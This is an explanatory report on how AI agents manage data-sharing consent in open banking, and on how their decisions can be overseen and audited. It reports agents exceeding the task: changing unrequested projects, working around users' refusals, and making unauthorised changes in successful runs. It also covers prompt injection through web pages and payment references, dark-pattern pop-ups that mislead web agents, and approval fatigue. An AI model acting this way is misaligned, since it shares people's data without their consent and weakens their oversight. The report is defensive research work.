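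Software updates can also widen an agent's access. Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, built a productivity assistant whose user had agreed to file access and web search. Six months later in the scenario, the platform added two tools, one that sent emails and one that tracked the user's behaviour. Without a safeguard, both tools were available immediately, as if the original consent covered them. When the researchers added a check that compared each tool with a record of what the user had agreed to, the new tools stayed off until the user approved them.

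This shows that the safeguard can work, but not how often companies add tools this way. The tests of vague instructions don't show that either. Each gives the agent a single task, so they also can't show how far permissions would drift over the three years in FDX's "keep it connected" example.

The best protection against drift is to start with the least access the task needs and get the person's fresh approval for anything wider. The agent should compare each new request with what the person last approved. This interrupts people more often, so they may stop paying attention. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. The rate may be high because most requests are reasonable, or because many users have stopped reading them.

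### Consent screens that steer the agent

Designers use the term "dark patterns" for screens that push people towards choices they might not otherwise make. An agent sent to find one piece of information may encounter a consent pop-up, and pressing "accept" is often the quickest way past it.

Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, built TrickyArena, a set of mock shopping, news, music and health websites with dark patterns that researchers can switch on and off. When a site had a single dark pattern, the six agents tested fell for it 41% of the time on average, but they ran on models that are long out of date, such as GPT-4o.

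*Before Acting, Change the State* (Yang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) used the same websites to test an agent running on GPT-5.6-Luna, a much newer model. The agent fell for the dark pattern in 29.5% of cases that contained only one, and for at least one in 54.4% of cases that contained several. The two studies used different agents and a different mix of cases, so the fall from 41% to 29.5% isn't a reliable measure of progress.

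The agent also did worse on requests for personal data than the 29.5% average suggests. The table combines descriptions of six such pop-ups from Ersoy's team with results for the unprotected agent from Yang's team.

| Pop-up | How it steers the user | Times it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Cookies, shopping site | "Accept All" is easy to find, but refusal is behind "more options" | 4 of 4 |
| Privacy settings, health site | Three kinds of data collection start switched on, and the user must turn off each one and save | 6 of 6 |
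| Terms of service, health site | Small grey text describes invasive settings above a green "agree" button | 6 of 6 |
| Privacy choices, music site | "Accept and continue" is prominent, but the alternatives are behind another button | 3 of 3 |
| Data sharing, music site | Sharing starts switched on | 0 of 3 |
| Data collection, news site | Accepting is easy, but refusal is behind "more options" | 0 of 3 |

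These pop-ups worked in 19 of 25 cases, compared with 7 of 63 for the other elements tested, such as sponsored products and free trials. In one case on the health site, the user wanted only the date of their last flu shot, but the agent was about to agree to broad use of their health data.

The samples are too small to show which designs are most dangerous. The cookie pop-up and the news site's pop-up both hid the option to refuse behind "more options", yet the first trick worked every time and the second never did. None of the sites was a bank or a budgeting app. The standard UK flow leaves less room for tricks on the bank's screens, but the app designs its own screens and may use them to ask for marketing consent or permission to pass data on.

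Dark patterns also work on people, but less often than on agents. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) compared the two on 700 tasks. On the 600 tasks with artificial websites, the dark patterns worked on agents 60% to 79% of the time and on people 31% of the time. The researchers had made these patterns harder to resist based on an agent's attempts, which may have exaggerated the gap, but the figures were similar on copies of real websites, at 55% to 71% for agents and 33% for people. When the researchers removed the dark patterns from the artificial sites, the agents completed almost every task and never reached the unwanted outcome. The models date from 2025, and a comparison between current models and people would be more useful.

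Warning the agent helps only a little. In tests by Ersoy's team, even step-by-step instructions for avoiding a particular dark pattern made agents only about 32% less susceptible on average. In a test by Yang's team, a general warning lowered the rate from 29.5% to 17.0%, but the agent accepted the music site's data-sharing pop-up all three times with the warning and never without it.

A separate program called Veer, built by Yang's team, did better. It works out what the user has authorised from their original instruction and never lets a web page add to it. Before each action, Veer predicts the result. If the action would also have an unauthorised effect, Veer corrects the page first, for example by switching off data sharing, and then lets the agent continue. With Veer, dark patterns worked in 4.5% of cases, and in none of the 25 cases in the table. The agent completed 86.4% of its tasks,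 slightly more than without Veer.

When the researchers made Veer block risky actions instead of correcting the page, the agent completed only 51.1% of its tasks. A bank that only refuses bad requests could similarly keep customers safe, but they might not get the service. In cases with several dark patterns at once, the patterns still got past Veer 14.7% of the time. Veer also failed all three times on a confusing checkbox that users had to tick to avoid marketing emails. It is a separate program but uses the same language model as the agent, so some misunderstandings could affect both.

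### Hostile text in pages and tools

A language model receives both its user's instructions and the material it is working on as text, and can mistake one for the other. In an attack called prompt injection, someone puts instructions in a web page, document or tool description, hoping an agent will follow them. Bank data can contain such instructions too, because a stranger who sends the user a payment can write the reference that appears with it. An agent that manages consent might then approve sharing data with a company its user has never heard of.

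VentureBeat reported results from early 2026 in which the success of attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 varied widely with the setting. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 57.1% even with safeguards.

Newer models are much harder to attack. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded against browser agents running on Claude Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more resistant than GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to make unauthorised transactions or take excessive access. These models already have successors, so the figures may already overstate the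 risk from the newest models.

The remaining risk depends on how often attackers can try. When an earlier model, Opus 4.5, had an attack success rate of about 1%, Anthropic called that a meaningful risk and wrote that no browser agent was immune. A person who visits a malicious page once might be fairly safe, but an agent that reads hundreds of pages a day gives attackers many more chances.

Much of Opus 4.5's improvement against attacks came from safeguards outside the model. In Anthropic's tests with a persistent automated attacker, the attacker's success rate was 8.0% against the model alone and 1.4% with the company's improved safeguards. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends that ordinary application code check every action against the user's authorisation, and that a human approve every data export or change of access.

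If a mandate names one budgeting app and the bank checks requests against it, the bank will refuse to send data to another company, even when convincing hostile text has led the agent to request it. The agent should also have access to as little data as possible. An agent that can read only a current account can't leak a pension balance, although it also can't answer questions about the pension.

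These limits don't stop the agent from misusing the actions it is allowed to take. Hostile text could lead it to renew a permission that the customer wanted to end, and the bank would see an ordinary renewal. The bank also can't control any copy of the data that the agent already holds, so the software running the agent would have to block unapproved transfers.

### An operator that gains from sharing

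An agent may do exactly what its operator designed it to do and still share too much data. Suppose the company behind a budgeting app earns a fee whenever it passes a customer to a lender. The company can have its agent treat doubtful cases as approvals, or describe the lender's request favourably, without telling it to ignore the customer's wishes.

Jenkins and colleagues give a related example of a financial agent whose goals favour profit or lower liability. The agent might treat rich and poor customers differently, even though nobody intended it to discriminate.

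AI companies have growing reasons to want personal data. Kochar and colleagues note that some have begun to show ads. They cite OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT's advertisers don't receive conversations or memories, but add that advertisers can install a script that sends page views and purchases to OpenAI.

In October 2026, the researchers audited the documented privacy controls of 30 AI products from 18 companies:

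- 14 of 29 let users opt out of having their data sold or shared for advertising
- 7 of 29 let them opt out of its use for analytics or product improvement
- 6 of 30 let them opt out of human review

The researchers left out one product where a control didn't apply. The documentation didn't give the default for 60% of the settings and actions they found, so a user who changed nothing might not know what they had agreed to.

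The audit relied on what the companies had written and was done from the US, so it may have missed some controls. It found incentives and gaps in protection, but did not show that any company had made its agent share too much. A direct test would give the same model the same mandate and requests, changing only the operator's instructions and defaults. If the agent approved more requests under an operator that earned referral fees, the extra approvals would measure the effect of the conflict of interest.

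A check against the mandate would catch few of these cases. Suppose a mandate lets an agent share data with any of five lenders if this would help the customer. An agent that always contacts all five stays within its limits, even if two would have been enough.

The more direct remedy is to keep the agent's operator separate from the companies that receive the data, as India requires of its new consent managers. But someone has to pay for the agent, and customers who expect the service to be free may not want a subscription. The operator is also another company that could lose or misuse the data. Separate ownership isn't enough if the operator can accept commission from the recipients.

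### The third hop

Data can also travel further than the customer expects because of how a company built its service. A bank might send transactions to a company that links accounts, which passes them to a budgeting app. The app might then send them to an AI company's language model for analysis, and the agreement under which the bank shared the data may not cover that last transfer.

Data can spread further than the customer intended even when the agent has not made a bad decision. The slides for FDX's July webinar divide an AI product into the app the customer sees, the tools that fetch data, the software that coordinates the work and the language model. A different company may run each part, and the customer may recognise only the name on the app. Financial data may end up in conversation logs, transaction databases, a store of financial memories or a model's training data.

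Model companies often keep the data they receive for a while. Kochar and colleagues found that Google stores all prompts and answers sent through its Gemini API for 55 days to detect misuse. Even private modes can keep data after a conversation ends. Claude's incognito chats are kept for 30 days, Gemini's temporary chats for 72 hours, and Perplexity's incognito threads for 24 hours. If a budgeting app sent a customer's transactions through the Gemini API and the customer revoked the app's access the next day, Google could still have the transactions nearly eight weeks later.

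A request not to keep data may not reach every company in the chain, either. In another demonstration by Kochar's team, an agent researched a phone on eight publishers' websites and attached the user's privacy preference to each request. Publishers that honoured the preference stopped logging the visits, but the log kept by the AI company that carried the requests was almost unchanged. It still recorded which sites the agent had visited, in what order and with what questions.

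The surest way to prevent the third hop is to run the model on the customer's device or the app's own computers, which FDX reports is becoming more practical. But smaller models may be less capable, and the app has to pay for the extra computing. Sending the model only a merchant code works for a supermarket purchase, but a transfer to a friend might be rent, a loan or a share of dinner, and the model can't classify it without more context.

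FDX members have also suggested attaching to the data a record of which companies handled it and where it went. A customer or bank could then find out that the model provider had handled the data, but the record wouldn't stop the provider from keeping it.

### Sharing that cannot be undone

An agent that fails at one company will often try another. This is sensible when it is looking up train times, but when it is sharing personal data, each failed attempt may leave some of that data with the company.

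Suppose a customer asks an agent to apply for a loan. The agent sends a year of the customer's transactions to one broker, whose website then crashes. It sends them to a second, which doesn't accept self-employed customers, and then to a third, which completes the application. The customer sees one successful result, but three companies now have the customer's transactions. If each broker completed 40% of applications, an agent that kept trying until it succeeded would send the data to 2.5 brokers on average.

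A test that checked only whether the loan application went through would count this as a success. *Task Success Is Not Enough* instead examines every change the agent made along the way. In 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, the agent also made an unauthorised change.

The agent can reduce the damage by releasing data in stages. It could ask whether a broker accepts self-employed customers before revealing anything about this customer, then share an approximate income, and send transactions only to a broker that is ready to proceed. Some brokers won't give an answer until they have the full data, so the customer may lose a few offers. A limit on the number of recipients would also help. With a limit of one, the agent would have to ask for approval again after the first website crashed.

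In a travel-booking demonstration by Kochar and colleagues, the user decides for each type of action whether the agent may act without asking. If the user hasn't decided, the agent must ask first, for example before buying a non-refundable ticket or sending passport details to an airline. This protects people who never open the settings, but it also stops the agent from finishing an urgent booking while they are asleep.

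If an access token expires after ten minutes, a thief who steals it has little time to use it, and an agent that goes wrong has to keep renewing its token to go on collecting data. But ten minutes is enough to download a year of transactions. Frequent renewal also makes the service depend on the system that issues tokens. If that system fails overnight, an app that prevents overdrafts might miss the morning's payments.

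### What a valid credential proves

Suppose an agent's mandate covers three mortgage brokers, and the agent chooses one that the customer complained about last week. The bank sends the data even though the customer didn't want this broker to have it, because the agent has a valid token, the customer's signature is genuine, and the broker is on the list.

A valid credential shows that the customer authorised the agent, and a mandate shows the limits the customer set. Neither can show that the customer wanted a particular choice the agent made within those limits. The bank could reduce this uncertainty by accepting only mandates that name a single recipient, but then the customer would have to compare the brokers themselves, which they had hoped to leave to the agent.

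A separate program that monitored the customer's messages might have detected the complaint, but it would need access to private conversations. If it used a language model to interpret them, it could also misread a joke or be misled by hostile text. The bank's simpler check is harder to fool because it uses only the request and the mandate, but this also means it can't detect that the customer has changed their mind until someone updates the mandate.

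## When should the agent ask, and how can its decisions be checked?

A customer can change their mind without updating the mandate, so the agent has to ask them about some decisions. But people who get too many questions stop reading them. The agent should ask only about requests that would widen access or end a service, and summarise its other decisions. Someone also needs to check a random sample of the decisions it made alone.

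### What makes people look closely

Software developers already routinely answer permission requests from AI agents. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who used coding agents such as Claude Code and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

Of the respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. About three-quarters (76.6%) paid more attention to requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% did so for requests they hadn't expected. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to grant access when it was read-only, and 81.3% when the request had clear limits.

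A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee used to worry about permissions but "stopped caring" because the requests were so similar. Another described having three hours to deliver some work and reading nothing. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or time pressure, so software shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference.

Anthropic measured the effect of fatigue more directly. In an experiment described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers used the coding agent, and partway through each session the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to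 be careful. Anthropic was also making the case for an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. In an earlier Anthropic test, described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, such a reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach, mostly by misjudging whether the user's consent covered the action.

Asking more often can make people less safe. Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that asks five questions with one that asks hundreds. The second system gives people more chances to stop a harmful action, but by the three-hundredth request they are likely to approve without reading the request.

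### What the agent may do and what the user asked for

Some of the interviewees' agents did more than they were asked while staying within their permissions. One person gave an agent access to a whole workspace but asked it to change a single project, and it changed others as well. Salerno and colleagues advise designers to separate what an agent is allowed to do from what the user asked it to do. In data sharing, the mandate would limit what the agent may do, and the agent would also record the request it was working on. If a customer asked it to fix a broken connection to one bank, it would have no reason to renew the connections to two others, even if the mandate allowed that.

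Another interviewee refused several requests. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected those refusals. The researchers suggest letting people choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, if a customer refuses to connect a savings account to a budgeting app, an agent that thinks the refusal covers only the connection might upload a savings statement instead. The customer needs a way to say that the app must not learn about their savings at all.

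### How far this applies to bank customers

The developers were at ease with read-only access, and reading a file usually does less damage than deleting one. But in open banking, permission to read is what exposes the customer. A better guide there is the developers' attitude to sensitive data, which 61.7% said they would never let an agent access.

Developers also face far more requests than bank customers. Someone with two apps and three banks might have six connections to renew four times a year, which makes 24 decisions. That is too few to cause the fatigue Anthropic measured, unless the same assistant also asks about emails, travel and shopping. Developers can also often restore a deleted file from a backup, whereas a customer can't take back a year of transaction data after sharing it. The study relied on volunteers describing their own habits, so its percentages are a rough guide even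 for developers.

Yan's simulated day of errands is closer to banking because it excluded people who worked in software. Yan compared people who approved every action with people who first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. Those who set rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the actions that went beyond the task. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked about 199 of these actions, they approved 133.

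One of those actions was reading recent bank transactions. Of the 35 people with standing rules, two had allowed this in advance and another 15 approved it when asked, so the agent read the transactions of 17 (49%), compared with 35% of those asked to approve every action. No real accounts were at stake, and the study doesn't show why people with rules approved more. It shows that "ask" is a weak safeguard if the person approves most requests. A "never" rule is safer for data people are sure they don't want to share.

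### Testing understanding before consent

A designer could make people slow down by testing their understanding. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* reports an experiment in which 293 parents considered a children's learning app. The researchers randomly assigned each parent to one of six designs, all containing the same privacy policy, and then gave them a six-question quiz that required five correct answers to pass. In three of the designs, parents who failed reviewed the material and tried again, and those who failed twice couldn't consent.

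| Design | Passed first time | Passed by the second try | Median time for policy and first quiz | Found the process a burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 17.4% | No second try | 122 seconds | 17.4% |
| Highlighted text | 19.1% | No second try | 121 seconds | 19.1% |
| Highlighted text with simple explanations | 20.8% | 35.4% | 117 seconds | 40.8% |
| Plain text, then timed slides | 41.7% | 54.2% | 152 seconds | 31.2% |
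| Highlighted text in timed sections | 30.6% | No second try | 162 seconds | 24.5% |
| Timed sections with simple explanations | 14.5% | 43.6% | 138 seconds | 43.6% |

The slides had the best results, perhaps because people saw the main terms twice. But after the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons, no design was reliably better than plain text. More help didn't consistently improve the results, since the timed sections with explanations had the lowest first-time pass rate. A second try took a median of about one to two and a half minutes more, depending on the design. About two-thirds of those who retook the quiz improved, though they were answering the same questions again.

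In the three designs without a second try at the test on the policy, people could consent whatever their score. Of the 110 who failed, 107 (97.3%) consented, as did 31 of the 32 who passed. Understanding the policy made almost no difference to whether people agreed. The decision was hypothetical, so some may have judged the app and ignored the policy. The analysis left out 914 of the 1,207 people who started, most of whom had dropped out near the beginning.

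### Does a quiz belong at the signing of a mandate?

A two-minute quiz would be hard to justify at every renewal, but it is easier to justify when the customer signs the mandate. Signing happens only once a year, it is the last time the customer is certain to be present, and a misunderstanding at that point could affect every later decision.

A strict pass mark would shut out too many people. In the three designs that required a pass, 84 of the 151 participants (56%) still hadn't passed after two tries. On the first try, 11.8% of people with a high school education passed, compared with 32.1% of those with a graduate degree, although the experiment was too small to compare these groups reliably. A strict quiz might exclude some of the people who most need help managing their connections.

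A better quiz would ask about situations the agent is likely to meet, such as "A loan broker asks for the same transactions as your budgeting app. What will the agent do?" Under the budgeting mandate, the agent refuses. A customer who answers "It will ask me" may have misread the mandate, or may have said what they want the agent to do. The screen should explain that the agent will refuse without asking, and offer to change the mandate.

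If the customer still gets a question wrong, the agent could lose only the power that the question covered. For example, if someone doesn't realise that the agent can renew a connection without asking, their mandate would require it to ask first. They could still use the agent, but it would ask them a few more questions. No published experiment has tested this kind of quiz, and the parents' scores measured only what they understood at the time. A customer who passes in January may have forgotten the terms by June, so the later checks are still necessary.

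### A schedule of oversight

Whether the agent should act or ask depends on the likely harm of a mistake and the burden a question puts on the user, as in the cost rule for predictions. This schedule applies that idea to the budgeting mandate.

| Level | Decisions | What the customer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Decide silently | Renew an unchanged permission for an app the customer uses | A receipt they can open at any time |
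| Report in a digest | Narrow the data; refuse a new company or purpose; let an unused permission lapse after an unanswered question | A summary every three months, with a way to reverse each decision |
| Ask first | Add an account or type of data; withdraw a permission; renew an unused one; continue after the app changes owner | One specific question, with the consequences of each answer |
| End the mandate | 12 months have passed; the agent's operator changes; the customer cancels | A notice in advance where possible, and a new mandate to sign |

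A customer with six connections would get four digests a year, plus a question when something changed, instead of 24 renewal requests. Each digest should list unusual decisions first and give only the total number of routine renewals. It should also link to the consent dashboards, because Australian participants in the research on 90-day notices disliked messages that gave them nothing to do.

Under the mandate, a permission lapses on its end date if the customer doesn't answer. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the person can cancel. This would suit an agent narrowing the data an app receives, but using a countdown before sharing new data would mean treating silence as consent.

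The timing of a question matters when a task has several steps. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents that made mistakes. They checked the work partway through some tasks, at points a model chose to minimise total time, and only at the end of others. Participants finished 13.54% faster with the checks along the way, and 81% preferred them. The model assumes people can correct a mistake and redo the work. They may not be able to undo data sharing, so an agent applying for loans should ask before the first broker receives any transactions, even if a later check would save time.

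Customers should be able to change a request as well as accept or reject it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a version of this in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, where a person can confirm an action or take back control and change its details. A customer might accept a request for savings data but cut it from 12 months to three. The agent would have to agree the shorter period with the app first, because under the UK standard the customer can't edit the terms at the bank.

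People also scrutinise some questions more than others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of single permission requests, according to Anthropic. Part of the gap arises because plans leave more room for disagreement, but it still supports asking customers to review a year's arrangements together when they sign a mandate.

### A receipt for each decision

The agent should produce a receipt for every decision, including those it makes silently. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a security specification for AI agents, requires receipts for refused and postponed actions as well as approved ones. Its receipts include the action, the people and software involved, the rule applied, any human approval, the outcome and a digital signature. A receipt for the routine renewal under the budgeting mandate might look like this.

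| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Renewed on 4 April 2027, until 3 July |
| Who decided | The agent, without asking the customer |
| Data and recipient | Balances and 12 months of transactions from the account ending 4821, to the budgeting app's company |
| Purpose | Household spending and balance forecasts |
| Rule applied | Renew if the customer has opened the app in the past 90 days (mandate signed 4 January 2027) |
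| Evidence | The customer last opened the app on 28 March |
| Outcome | The app confirmed the renewal |
| How to reverse it | Stop sharing; ask the app to delete the data |
| What can't be reversed | The app may already have used or passed on the data |

The second line stops the agent from later counting its own renewal as the customer's approval. The receipt also has to record the mandate as it stood when the agent made the decision. *CATP* (2026), a design for authorising agents and recording what they do, copies this information from the record made at that time. If the software looked up the current mandate instead, a rule the customer added in June could make an April renewal look like a violation.

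*CATP* acknowledges that a receipt can't prove that the computer that produced it was honest. *Notarized Agents (2026)* proposes that the service receiving the agent's request sign the receipt. The service would encrypt the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and file it in a log that the owner can search. If an agent shared savings data with a lender and left this out of its own records, the bank's receipt would still show it. A UK bank wouldn't normally see a routine renewal of consent, so the app would have to sign the receipt for it. If the agent refused a request without contacting the bank or the app, neither could sign a receipt for the refusal.

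According to StandICT.eu's *Privacy technologies*, the international standard ISO/IEC TS 27560 covers consent receipts that people can keep and consent records that systems can exchange, and was under revision in July 2026. In the Data Standards Body's 2022 research, people valued getting a receipt when they consented and wanted it to explain how to withdraw. The Data Standards Body also suggested exploring receipts for when a consent expires and when the company has deleted the data. If an agent's decision to share data were reversed, these later receipts would show whether the reversal had worked.

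How a customer reverses the agent's decision depends on what the agent decided. If it granted or renewed a permission, the customer withdraws the permission and asks for the data to be deleted, though copies may remain. If it refused a request, the customer approves the request, unless the offer has expired. If it withdrew a permission, the customer may have to authenticate again or repeat the whole consent flow. After any reversal, the agent should ask whether the customer wants to change only this decision or also the rule behind it. Otherwise, it might make the same mistake at the next renewal.

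### Auditing a random sample

Receipts show what the agent did, but few customers will read them all. An auditor can find out how often the agent gets things wrong by asking customers about decisions chosen at random:

1. Draw the sample from all receipts, including refusals, and use the banks' and apps' copies where they exist.
2. Describe the request as it stood at the time, and ask what the customer would have wanted.
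3. Reveal what the agent did and what followed, such as which company received the data and which service kept working.
4. Ask whether the customer objects, and why.

The second step comes before the third because people who see an AI system's decision before forming their own view tend to agree with it, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out. The customer also needs to see the consequences of the decision. They have little reason to object to "Renewed for 90 days", but they might object to "the app passed your transactions to two suppliers".

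Suppose customers object to 6 of 200 decisions, a rate of 3%. Another sample of 200 would probably give a slightly different number, so the auditor should report a range. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate one and works well for small percentages. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* the sample size and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

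With *p* = 0.03 and *n* = 200, this gives about 1.4% to 6.4%, so the agent's true objection rate could plausibly be less than half the observed 3% or more than twice as high. If nobody objected to any of the 200 decisions, the upper limit would still be about 1.9%.

The agent would take years to make 200 decisions for one customer, so the auditor should choose 200 customers and ask each about one decision. The auditor would learn less by asking the same person about several, because someone who dislikes one renewal may dislike them all. The agent could also put one or two randomly chosen decisions in each customer's digest. This might reveal an outdated mandate, though it wouldn't measure the agent's error rate for that customer.

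Customers may approve audited decisions as carelessly as they approve permission requests. The auditor could measure this by adding a few invented decisions that clearly break the mandate, after telling customers that the audit will include some. If customers objected to only 60% of the invented decisions and 3% of the real ones, this would suggest about 5% of the real decisions were mistakes, assuming that customers miss real mistakes equally often and never object to correct decisions. Real mistakes are probably harder to spot, so the true rate could be higher.

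An objection doesn't always mean the agent made a mistake. A customer might object to a renewal because the app later raised its prices, which the agent couldn't have predicted. The answer from the second step helps the auditor tell these objections from real mistakes. The auditor should also report how many people didn't respond, since customers who ignore the audit may also ignore the digests.

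### Why complaints aren't enough

Counting complaints would be cheaper but could understate the agent's error rate, because customers can complain only if they notice a decision, recognise that it was wrong and find out whom to tell. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions and 300 are wrong. If customers notice a fifth of the mistakes and report a quarter of those, the operator receives 15 complaints, and the error rate appears to be 0.15% instead of 3%.

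People can also feel in control when they have little protection. Yan's participants reported feeling a similarly high level of control under all the arrangements, although those who had standing rules let more unnecessary actions through.

Complaints are a biased as well as incomplete record of an agent's mistakes. A customer notices when the agent wrongly disconnects an app, because the app stops working, but may not notice when it wrongly shares pension data, because everything keeps working. A company that adjusted its agent to reduce complaints would therefore make it share more data and withdraw consent less often, even if wrongful sharing was the bigger problem.

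### Separate rates for separate decisions

A single error rate can hide the same problem, because most of an agent's decisions are likely to be routine renewals. The six objections in 200 might break down like this.

| Decision | Number in sample | Objections | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewals | 170 | 1 | 0.6% | 0.1% to 3.3% |
| Grants | 20 | 4 | 20% | 8.1% to 41.6% |
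| Withdrawals | 10 | 1 | 10% | 1.8% to 40.4% |
| All | 200 | 6 | 3% | 1.4% to 6.4% |

Customers objected to one in five grants, the decisions that are hardest to undo, even though they objected to only 3% of decisions overall. If the agent made more routine renewals next year, the overall rate would fall even if its grants were no better. Refusals need their own rate too, because otherwise an agent could appear safe by refusing everything.

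The intervals for grants and withdrawals are too wide to be much use, so the auditor should sample more of these decisions than their share of the total. If customers objected to 40 of 200 grants, the rate would still be 20%, but the interval would narrow to 15.0% to 26.1%. To calculate an overall rate from such a sample, the auditor would have to weight the rate for each kind of decision by how often the agent makes it.

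The results can then change when the agent asks. In the earlier example, where a wrong grant was 40 times as bad as asking a question, the agent could act alone only if fewer than 2.5% of its grants were wrong. Even the lower limit here, 8.1%, is well above that, so the agent should ask before every grant. It could keep renewing routine permissions silently, because a mistaken renewal usually does less harm. Ten withdrawal decisions are too few to justify letting it withdraw consent alone.
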